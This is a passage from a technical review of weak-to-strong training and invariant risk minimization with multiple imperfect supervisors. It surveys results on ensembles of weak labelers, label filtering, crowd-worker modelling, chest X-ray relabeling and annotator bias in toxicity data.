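$$\text{teacher: } p_T + (\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 M, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2 M.$$

Here $M$ measures how far apart the groups lie in the teacher's features, and $p_T \ge 2$ is one more than the number of dimensions the teacher uses to represent the group. The student always does better than the teacher if $\eta_u = \eta_\ell$, but it can do worse if the minority shares differ, even with unlimited weak labels. With $p_T = 2$, $M = 20$ and a balanced test set, a teacher trained on 40% minority examples has an error of 2.2. The student's error is 1 if its training set also has 40% minority examples, and 2.8 if it has only 10%.

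The experiments used five pretrained vision models, which form ten teacher-student pairs, and four datasets. Liu and colleagues froze each model and trained only a final classification layer. In Waterbirds and ImageNet-9, the background tends to match the class, and in BFFHQ, age correlates with gender. They built the fourth dataset, BG-COCO, from images of cats and dogs in indoor and outdoor scenes. Minority examples make up at most 5% of each original training set.

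The results matched the theory. Giving the student more balanced data increased its gain over the teacher when the teacher had learned from balanced data, but reduced the gain when the teacher had learned from the original unbalanced data.

When they retrain the student on its most confident examples, the remedy mentioned earlier, they keep the teacher's labels but use the loss

$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q},$$

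where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label. As $q$ approaches zero this becomes the usual cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, which grows without limit as $p$ falls. For positive $q$ it cannot exceed $1/q$, so a wrong label that the student firmly rejects has less influence.

Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement was 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on BFFHQ, 7.5% on BG-COCO and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. Accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds improved by a mean of 21.1%, also in relative terms. When the teacher's data were unbalanced and the student's were balanced, selecting confident examples added 4.8 percentage points on Waterbirds and the special loss added 1.0. The confident examples here included fewer from the minority group, so retraining works partly by making the student's data more like the teacher's.

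These groups differ in their inputs, as in the original cow example, and one teacher labels all of them. A developer could treat the groups as environments, but an invariance penalty would not protect the student from the teacher's errors. The teacher gives an input the same label whichever group it came from, so a student that exactly copies the teacher satisfies the invariance condition. In a related distinction, Burns and colleagues call training on easy examples with correct labels a classic covariate shift problem and describe their main setup as closer to concept shift, a change in how labels depend on inputs.

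### Several supervisors on the same items

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* that adding supervisors does not always help much. They finetuned five small language models from different families on SciQ, rewritten as yes-or-no questions, and the models answered 68.5% to 73.1% of test questions correctly. These models then labeled further questions for a student with about 7 billion parameters, which reached 89.8% when trained on correct labels instead. The experiment lacks the penalty but otherwise matches the proposal well, because the supervisors label the same inputs and the source of each label is known.

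Cui and colleagues compare three ways of using the labels. The simplest averages the student's losses on the different sets of labels, with fixed weights. FlyingSquid, a label model, merges the labels into one probability per item before the student trains. In the Bayesian method, the student outputs positive numbers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ that describe a distribution over possible class probabilities, and its main loss for a label $k$ is

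$$-\ln \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_K}.$$

This is ordinary cross-entropy for the student's average class probabilities, so the method differs from averaging mainly in an extra penalty on misplaced confidence. The table gives the student's accuracy, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points.

| Labels for the student | Without confidence loss | With confidence loss |
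|---|---|---|
| Best single supervisor of the first three | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Three supervisors, averaged | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| Three supervisors, label model | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| Three supervisors, Bayesian | 81.9% | 85.0% |
| Best single supervisor of all five | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Five supervisors, averaged | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Five supervisors, label model | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| Five supervisors, Bayesian | 83.1% | 86.6% |

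Using five supervisors was better than using the best one only with the confidence loss, when averaging gained 1.0 point and the Bayesian method gained 2.3. Even without a gain, using all five is useful because a developer without correct labels may not know which supervisor is best, and the worst one produced a student with only 77.5% accuracy.

The reported PGR gains look larger, but the comparison is uneven because Cui and colleagues average a combined student's PGR over all its supervisors, including the weaker ones. Without the confidence loss, the student trained by averaging five supervisors therefore scores 0.64 and the student of the best single supervisor scores 0.60, although both have the same accuracy.

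They also tested text generation, with a student that extracts details such as names from requests to a home assistant. The student scored 0.748 with correct labels, 0.702 with the best single supervisor, 0.716 with the average of five supervisors and 0.721 with the Bayesian method. Both gains over the best single supervisor exceed the standard deviations between runs (0.007 to 0.013), but the difference between averaging and the Bayesian method does not.

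The gains are modest partly because the supervisors share many errors. On the yes-or-no task, any two weak models agreed on roughly 75% of test questions, which Cui and colleagues take as a sign that the models complement each other. But two supervisors with 71% accuracy and independent errors would agree on only 59%. At 75% agreement, both are wrong on about 16% of questions, twice as often as if their errors were independent. Dawid and Skene's formula assumes independent errors, so it would overestimate their accuracy at 85%.

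These agreement rates also indicate what scalar IRM would do. For labels of $+1$ and $-1$ that depend only on the input, $\langle g_e, g_{e'}\rangle$ is the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate, and these inner products determine the weights. If every pair of supervisors agreed on exactly 75% of items, all the weights would be equal and IRM would return the plain average.

If the rates differ, a supervisor who agrees less with the others can get more weight. Suppose supervisors 1 and 2 agree on 80% of items and each agrees with supervisor 3 on 70%. Scalar IRM gives the three supervisors weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. But if their errors are independent, supervisor 3 is the least accurate, at 76% compared with 89% for the other two.

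*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary weak-to-strong training often leaves the student worse than its supervisors when the data distribution shifts. It proposes RAVEN, a method that learns how much weight to give each weak model while training the student, and reports that more accurate models received higher weights. In experiments on image classification, text classification and preference alignment, RAVEN outperformed the alternatives by over 30% on tasks with a distribution shift and matched or surpassed them on tasks without one. Like an invariance penalty, RAVEN needs to know which model produced each label, but it uses this information to favor some supervisors over others. Its success is therefore evidence for recording the source of each label, but not for requiring one predictor to suit every supervisor.

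The scalar IRM calculations assume a student that can reproduce every supervisor's labels. With a student that filters out every error, scalar IRM returns zero whenever the supervisors differ in skill, as in the filtered version of Example C. Real students fall between these two extremes. Burns and colleagues found that their strongest students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, but they expect superhuman models to be very good at imitating people.

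### Supervisors with different strengths

Multiple supervisors help more when each covers something the others don't. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) divides the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, among two, four or eight teachers. With eight teachers, each covers 125 classes. The teachers are classifiers built on AlexNet, an early image network, and the student is a classifier built on a much stronger pretrained vision model.

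The student first learns from a generalist teacher that covers every class. For each image, the method then picks the specialist whose output is closest to the student's current prediction. It discards labels that disagree too much with the predictions of the student and its specialized copies, then retrains the student. The process repeats with more and narrower specialists.

When an oracle always picked the right specialist, each doubling of the number of teachers raised label accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. The student's own choices achieved about two thirds of this gain. With eight specialists and the filtering step, the method beat the single generalist by more than 15% in PGR. On DomainNet, which contains six visual styles such as sketches and paintings, six specialists beat the generalist by 17% when teachers gave a single class and 14% when they gave a score for every class.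 Liu and Alahi do not compare the method with averaging the specialists' labels.

Averaging and an invariance constraint would probably both work badly here. A teacher that covers 125 classes mislabels every image from the other 875. For any class, one teacher is often right and the other seven are always wrong, so the average label given the truth differs greatly between teachers. Assigning one teacher to each image avoids this problem, but then each teacher labels different images, so the environments barely overlap and an invariance penalty has almost nothing to compare.

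Boosting creates different strengths by training supervisors in sequence. *EnsemW2S* begins with one pretrained model and trains up to five copies of it, each concentrating on the tokens (words or pieces of words) that earlier copies got wrong. To answer a new question, it adds up the copies' probabilities for each next token, with weight

$$a_j = \ln\frac{1 - \epsilon_j}{\epsilon_j} - \ln\frac{1 - \epsilon_0}{\epsilon_0}$$

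on copy $j$. Here $\epsilon_j$ is the copy's weighted error rate on questions with correct answers, and $\epsilon_0$ is the pretrained model's error rate before any finetuning. A copy must beat the pretrained model to receive a positive weight.

The main experiments use copies with 3 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion. The student trains on the correctly labeled questions that the copies learned from, plus new questions that the copies answered. The table shows the student's accuracy on three question-answering datasets. In the "hard" rows, the correctly labeled questions are easy and the new ones are hard.

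| Test questions | Correctly labeled questions only | Plus answers from one copy | Plus answers from the ensemble | With correct answers to the new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 56.0% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| Quartz | 83.5% | 85.0% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| Math-mc | 62.9% | 62.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% |
| ARC, hard | 45.4% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 51.2% |
| Quartz, hard | 82.5% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
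| Math-mc, hard | 49.0% | 55.9% | 59.7% | 60.9% |

The student scored 1.3 to 3.9 percentage points higher when trained on the ensemble's answers than on a single copy's. In two of the six rows, the single copy's answers added nothing to what the student had learned from the correct labels. The comparison is with one copy rather than a plain average of several, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the boosting weights.

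*EnsemW2S* uses correct labels where the proposal would use disagreement between supervisors. The labels are used to train each new copy of a pretrained model on what the earlier copies got wrong, and to determine the weights. To add an invariance penalty, a developer would have to keep each copy's answers separate instead of merging them. Because all the copies start from the same model, they may share its systematic errors, and boosting can correct these only where the labeled questions expose them.

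### Deciding which labels to trust

A developer can also discard labels that are probably wrong. One simple filter keeps only the examples on which two weak teachers agree. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, compare this filter with a learned one that needs only one teacher. Their trust function is a small neural network that estimates the probability that an answer is correct from the teacher's internal activations at the end of the answer. They train it on a benchmark with known answers, then apply it unchanged to other benchmarks and keep the labels with the highest scores.

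The table shows results for four of the eight students, averaged over five multiple-choice benchmarks. The teachers, the smallest models in the OLMo2 and Qwen3 families, score 43.1% and 52.6%. Every method trains on the same number of examples.

| Student | Before training | Random weak labels | Two teachers agree | Trust function | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
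| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Keeping only labels on which the teachers agreed helped the two larger OLMo2 students but made the larger Qwen3 students worse than training on random weak labels. Agreement between two models therefore does not reliably identify the labels that will help a student. The trust function did better than agreement in all eight comparisons. With the Qwen3 teacher, 98% of the labels it kept were correct. Students trained with the trust function were statistically indistinguishable from those trained on correct labels in five comparisons, better in one and worse in two.

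Part of the benefit may come from selecting easier examples. In a chess test, the filter favored puzzles with lower difficulty ratings, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried a random selection of puzzles with the same spread of ratings. This selection raised the accuracy of a student with 1.7 billion parameters from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the 25.4% achieved with the trust function. It lowered the accuracy of a student with 14 billion parameters from 38.1% to 35.9%, while the trust function raised it to 44.1%. Difficulty therefore explains little of the benefit for larger students.

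Trust functions assume that the same internal activations indicate an error on both the labeled benchmark and the new task. This assumption held well enough between benchmarks with the same answer format, but the filter performed worse when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. The filter is also trained on correct answers, which provide outside information about the truth that disagreement between supervisors cannot.

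Filtering could make an invariance penalty less harmful by narrowing the supervisors' differences in skill. If it raised the accuracy of the earlier supervisors from 90% and 70% to 98% and 95%, the truth's IRMv1 penalty would fall from 0.0576 to about 0.003 per supervisor. But a filter may keep different items for each supervisor, and then their inputs would no longer have the same distribution. To keep the inputs the same, the developer would have to use only the items on which every supervisor's label passes the filter, and these would probably be the easier ones.

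## Observed data in which the labeler differs between datasets

In most real datasets, the inputs change when the labeler does. Hospitals have different patients as well as different radiologists, and people who rate products usually write the review text that their ratings label. When a model does badly with a new labeler, either change could be the reason. Crowdsourced datasets come closest to having the same inputs for every labeler, because many workers label items from a single pool.

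### Crowd workers as environments

*Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) treats each crowd worker as a source domain, meaning an environment that supplies training data, and experts as the target domain. It assumes each worker's labels are correct under that worker's understanding of the task, whereas most earlier methods treat them as unreliable versions of the correct labels. The goal is to predict how an expert would label new text.

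The task is named entity recognition, which involves finding the names in a sentence and classifying each one as a person, an organization and so on. In one sentence about an athlete's "World Cup win", a majority vote mislabels "World Cup" because two of the three workers label it an organization, while the third worker and the expert label it a miscellaneous name.

The training data consist of 5,985 sentences from 400 news articles, with labels from 47 workers. The average worker labeled only 6% of the sentences, so the workers did not all see the same ones, but Zhang and colleagues treat the distribution of sentences as essentially the same for each worker.

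Their model starts from BERT, a pretrained language model, and keeps its weights fixed. They insert small trainable layers called adapters, whose weights depend on the worker. Worker $a$ has a learned vector $e^a$, and a shared matrix $\Theta$ turns it into that worker's adapter weights:

$$V_a = \Theta\, e^a.$$

The model can therefore predict how any of the 47 workers would label a sentence. To predict the expert's labels without having seen any, Zhang and colleagues use the average of the workers' vectors. Because $V_a$ is linear in $e^a$, the expert's adapter weights are then the average of the workers' adapter weights. This method gives each worker a separate predictor, whereas IRM would look for one predictor that suits every worker and could put negative weight on some workers.

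The table shows F1 scores on test sentences with expert labels. F1 combines the share of predicted names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Pool all labels and ignore who gave them | 74.36 |
| Majority vote | 75.28 |
| Model each worker's bias in the output layer | 76.51 |
| Model each worker's bias one layer earlier | 76.79 |
| Worker-specific adapters, averaged for the expert | 77.95 |

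The adapters gain 3.6 points over pooling and 1.2 over the next best method. The experts contributed nothing to training, so this result shows transfer to a new labeler, with inputs that hardly change. The three methods that use the workers' identities do better than the two that don't, but all three use the identities to let predictions differ between workers, and none applies an invariance penalty.

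A few expert labels helped much more than a better way of combining the workers. With expert labels for 1% of the training sentences, about 60, the model could learn the expert's vector directly, and F1 rose to 80.97, compared with 72.35 from training on those expert labels alone. With 5%, F1 was 84.29, compared with 79.33 from the expert labels alone, and with expert labels for every sentence it was 90.06, compared with 89.52. Zhang and colleagues chose the most informative sentences for the smaller sets, so 60 random ones might help less. This agrees with Li and Cai's result that a small set of clean labels can supply what the weak labels lack.

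### Chest X-rays with labels from different sources

In a few cases, medical datasets keep the same images and change only the labeler. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that models transfer poorly between chest X-ray datasets mainly because of changes in the labels rather than the images.

The first case is a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which a computer program originally labeled. Two later projects relabeled some of its images by hand. For pneumonia, the original and new labels agreed only 10%, measured by F1. The two relabelings agreed better with each other, at 73% for lung opacity, the one category they shared. Part of the disagreement about pneumonia probably comes from differing definitions, because one project's radiologists marked lung opacity and Cohen and colleagues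 also count those marks as pneumonia.

MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, has two sets of labels for the same images, extracted from the radiologists' written reports by two programs, CheXpert and NegBio. Counting only definite answers, the programs disagreed most often about fractures, on 0.6% of cases, a figure that is low partly because fractures are rare. In the sample that Cohen and colleagues use, CheXpert marks 972 images as showing a fracture and NegBio marks 696. When the two give opposite answers, CheXpert is the one that marks a fracture in all but one image. The programs therefore behave like the lenient and strict supervisors described earlier, so a developer would have to center their labels first.

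Agreement between the two programs is also weak evidence that they are right. When a radiologist checked a sample of the reports, the programs' agreement with the radiologist fell as low as 0.462 in F1, for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the central part of the chest, which contains the heart). Because both programs work from the same report, they will both miss anything its author overlooked or left out, and an invariance penalty across the two programs could not remove this shared error.

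Cohen and colleagues also trained a separate model on each dataset and tested it on the others. The models transferred well for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them, but badly for several other findings. They argue that a change in the images alone should not produce such uneven results. But different machines and patients could also affect subtle findings more than obvious ones, so the comparisons on identical images are stronger evidence that labeling matters.

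In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a single network to produce shared features, with a separate vector of final weights for each combination of dataset and finding. They penalized the distance between the weight vectors for the same finding in different datasets, which resembles IRM's requirement that these weights be the same. For masses, nodules, lung lesions, fibrosis and thickening of the lung's lining, the weights still differed despite the penalty, so fitting each dataset still required different predictions from the same features. To satisfy IRM, the network would have to discard features until the difference disappeared. The experiment compares weights, so it does not show whether forcing them to match would improve diagnosis.

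### Invariance methods across hospitals

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, test IRM on X-rays. They train on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, a Stanford dataset that shares its name with the labeling program, and test on PadChest, a Spanish dataset. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for some of the eight methods, with training settings chosen on data from the training hospitals. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features across environments.

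| Method | Average over eight findings | Pneumonia only |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.862 | 0.718 |
| IRM | 0.857 | 0.711 |
| VREx | 0.846 | 0.719 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.725 |
| CORAL | 0.855 | 0.756 |
| ERM trained on PadChest itself | 0.894 | 0.841 |

No method consistently beat ERM, and IRM was slightly worse on both tasks. The pneumonia scores also varied between runs, with standard deviations up to 0.076 for the methods that did not train on PadChest.

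This is a weak test of the proposal because the patients, machines and hospitals all change along with the labels. The labeling may not differ much between the two training environments, since one of the label sets for MIMIC-CXR comes from the same program that labeled the Stanford data. With only two environments, IRM could also remove very few error features.

The scores measure agreement with PadChest's labels rather than with the patients' actual condition. Physicians assigned 27% of the labels, and a neural network extracted the rest from reports. A model that predicted the actual condition would lose points wherever the labels are wrong. The model trained on PadChest may do best partly because it has learned the labelers' habits. Cohen and colleagues warn against finetuning a model on a hospital's own data because the model may just adapt to local biases in the labels.

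MIMIC-CXR would allow a cleaner experiment because its two label sets, each produced by a different program, cover the same images. A developer could treat the label sets as two environments, train with and without an invariance penalty, and score both models against radiologists' own readings of the images. However, the two programs may disagree too rarely for the penalty to have much effect.

### Labelers who also wrote the text

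In many language datasets, the people who supply the labels also write the inputs. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) study three such datasets in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* In MNLI, a worker reads a sentence and writes a second one that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The label therefore comes before the text the worker writes. If a worker tends to use the word "never" when writing contradictions, that word is an effect of the label, as color is in Colored MNIST, and IRM's original theory suits this kind of habit well.

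Geva and colleagues first gave BERT each worker's identity as an extra input. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, was not statistically significant. They then trained BERT to identify which worker wrote an example from the text alone. Its F1 scores were 0.76 to 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA workers, but below 0.5 on MNLI.

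Finally, they held out all the examples by certain workers and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on groups of five held-out workers than on the random split. The differences were mixed on the other two datasets, ranging from −9.5 to +6.5 points on CommonsenseQA and from −4.6 to +2.5 on MNLI.

A model might be less accurate on a held-out worker's examples because that worker writes harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved up to 30% of a worker's examples into the training set while keeping the size of the set the same. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points for the most productive workers, so the model had been missing something about how those workers write. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, which suggests the earlier differences there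 came mostly from difficulty.

These experiments show that a model can depend, through the text, on who produced its data. When supervisors all label the same inputs, the text gives no clue to who labeled it. The drops on OpenBookQA therefore do not estimate how badly a student would transfer from one rater of fixed answers to another.

Amazon-WILDS is the largest test of IRM in which each environment is a person, in this case a product reviewer. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) include it in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic changes between training and test data. They use 539,502 reviews, and the model predicts each review's star rating from its text. They train on 1,252 reviewers and test on both those reviewers and new ones. Besides average accuracy, they report accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, to see how well the model works for the people whose ratings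 it predicts worst.

| Method | Known reviewers, average | Known reviewers, 10th percentile | New reviewers, average | New reviewers, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.7% | 57.3% | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| CORAL | 73.4% | 55.1% | 71.1% | 52.9% |
| IRM | 72.9% | 54.7% | 70.5% | 52.4% |
| GroupDRO | 72.5% | 55.8% | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| Reweighting to balance the star ratings | 70.7% | 54.4% | 68.6% | 52.0% |

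On new reviewers, IRM scores 1.4 points below ERM on both the average and the 10th percentile, so the gap between the two measures is the same for both methods. The difference at the 10th percentile is less certain than the difference in averages, because the standard deviation between runs there is 0.8 points for both methods. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) reports results for a later method, Fish, on a larger version of the data with 7,676 reviewers. Fish matched ERM at the 10th percentile and had a lower average.

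ERM's accuracy varies across new reviewers by more than chance would explain, from 12% for one to 100% for another. If all of them were equally predictable, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at about 65%, well above the observed 53.8%. Koh and colleagues note that some reviewers may write text that reveals little about their rating, which no training method could fix.

Reviewers may also use the stars differently. Suppose one gives five stars to every product they love and another gives four. The average label for a glowing review then differs between them, so IRM treats the review's enthusiasm as a spurious feature, just as it treats the truth when supervisors differ in skill. But each rating records the reviewer's own opinion, so neither reviewer is wrong. Amazon-WILDS therefore measures how well a model adapts to new people's standards, and provides little evidence about whether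 it can recover a truth that all of them observe imperfectly.

### Toxicity ratings from a single pool of annotators

Koh and colleagues tested IRM on nine WILDS datasets, and it did worse than ERM on eight. The exception was CivilComments, a set of online comments with toxicity labels, where IRM raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 66.3%. The environments in CivilComments are the demographic groups that the comments mention, not the people who rated the comments.

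Adragna, Creager and colleagues study the same comments in more detail in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020). They select comments so that whether a comment mentions a particular group matches its toxicity label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. They then train logistic regression on features from a pretrained language model. The table gives accuracy in the test environment.

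| Group mentioned | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslims | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse people | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM does better for three of the four groups but remains far below the 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimate an ideal invariant model could reach. They used test data when choosing the training settings for both methods.

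Much of IRM's success appears to come from using comment length. When Adragna and colleagues represented each comment by the sum of its word vectors, IRM reached 62.3% accuracy in the test environment. When they used the average instead, which removes most of the information about length, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Length passed the invariance test because its relation to the label was stable across these environments. A length bias shared by all supervisors would pass for the same reason.

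Adragna and colleagues note that annotator bias could also make it harder for IRM to find the invariant relation, citing evidence that people are more likely to label a comment as toxic if it involves certain minorities. A fixed bias in the labels is enough to break invariance, even though the environments differ only in which comments they contain.

For example, suppose that half the comments in the original pool are toxic and, independently, half mention the group. Annotators mark every toxic comment as toxic, but also 20% of the harmless ones that mention the group. After the selection, about 12% of harmless comments are labeled toxic in the first training environment, 13% in the second and 2% in the test environment. True toxicity is therefore not an invariant representation, even though the same annotators labeled everything. With common inputs, these rates would not differ, because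 the mix of comments would stay the same.

### Errors and legitimate judgments

So far, we have treated any disagreement between supervisors as an error by at least one of them. That is right for questions with one correct answer, such as whether a bone is broken. It is less clearly right for ratings of toxicity, politeness or essay quality, where two careful people can understand the question the same way and still give different answers.

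Many cases lie between these. The two workers who labeled "World Cup" an organization were wrong under the labeling rules, but different rules could have made them right. Cohen and colleagues suspect that much of the variation in X-ray labels comes from radiologists' differing schools of thought and views about what is worth including in a report.

To separate the two kinds of disagreement, write supervisor $e$'s average label as

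$$g_e(x) = c(x) + j_e(x) + b_e(x),$$

where $c$ is the standard that all supervisors share, $j_e$ is a defensible judgment of supervisor $e$'s own, and $b_e$ is an error even by that supervisor's own standard. With common inputs, invariance depends only on the difference between two supervisors,

$$g_e - g_{e'} = (j_e - j_{e'}) + (b_e - b_{e'}).$$

IRM has access only to the sum of the two parts, so it cannot remove the errors and keep the judgments.

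This can lead to a result that no supervisor would accept. Suppose two raters track the quality of answers equally well, but one takes off two points for rudeness and the other takes off one. Rudeness is unrelated to quality, and the developer has centered the scores. ERM learns to take off 1.5 points. IRM gives the stricter rater a weight of $-1$ and the other a weight of $2$, so the penalty for rudeness disappears. If the raters were reacting to an irrelevant feature, removing the penalty would be a success, as in Example A. But both raters think rudeness matters and disagree only about how much, and the student still learns to ignore it. If both took off two points, IRM would keep the full penalty, whether it came from a value the raters shared or a prejudice.

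Differences in threshold cause another problem. Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged partly by the ratio of its width to that of the chest. Suppose one uses a cutoff of 0.50 and another 0.55, and that 70% of images fall below both cutoffs, 20% above both and 10% in between. The radiologists disagree only about the images in between. After centering, a representation is invariant only if these borderline images make up exactly 10% of the images at each of its values. The final predictor therefore gets no information about whether an image is borderline, which is probably what a doctor would most want to know.

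Scalar IRM handles this example better if the developer does not center the labels. Both radiologists' answers depend only on the image, so scalar IRM weights them equally, as ERM does. The student then predicts yes or no where the radiologists agree and gives no clear answer on the borderline images.

When the differences between labelers are legitimate, a developer may do better to predict each labeler's answer separately. Zhu and colleagues found that a predictor benefits from knowing the annotator, which matters much more when each annotator's answer is correct by that person's standard than when the aim is a single truth. The worker-specific adapters of Zhang and colleagues make predictions for each annotator. Cohen and colleagues recommend something similar for X-rays. They would name each output after its source, as in "NIH Pneumonia", and let the doctor see the outputs of several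 models side by side.

With such a model, the developer must still decide whose standard to apply to a new input. The standard could be the average of all labelers or the judgment of a named expert. For the safety of a language model's answers, it might be a written policy. The developer cannot settle this choice from the labels, for much the same reason that the labels cannot determine the truth in Li and Cai's examples.

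Consistency also doesn't show that a disagreement is legitimate, because a consistent mistake is as predictable as a consistent opinion. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 85% of the crowd workers' labels and predicted the rest. The worker-specific model reached an F1 of 77.12, compared with 68.15 for the pooled model, so the workers' individual habits were fairly predictable. But at least some habits of the ten workers who agreed least with the experts were errors by the experts' standard, since removing those workers raised the pooled model's F1 on expert labels from 74.36 to 76.73 and the worker-specific model's from 77.95 to 78.23.

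Asking the same person to label an item twice can reveal random mistakes, but not a systematic error, which the person would repeat. Evidence from outside the labels can settle a factual question, as a biopsy does for a suspicious region on a mammogram, but not a question of judgment, such as how many points an answer should lose for rudeness.
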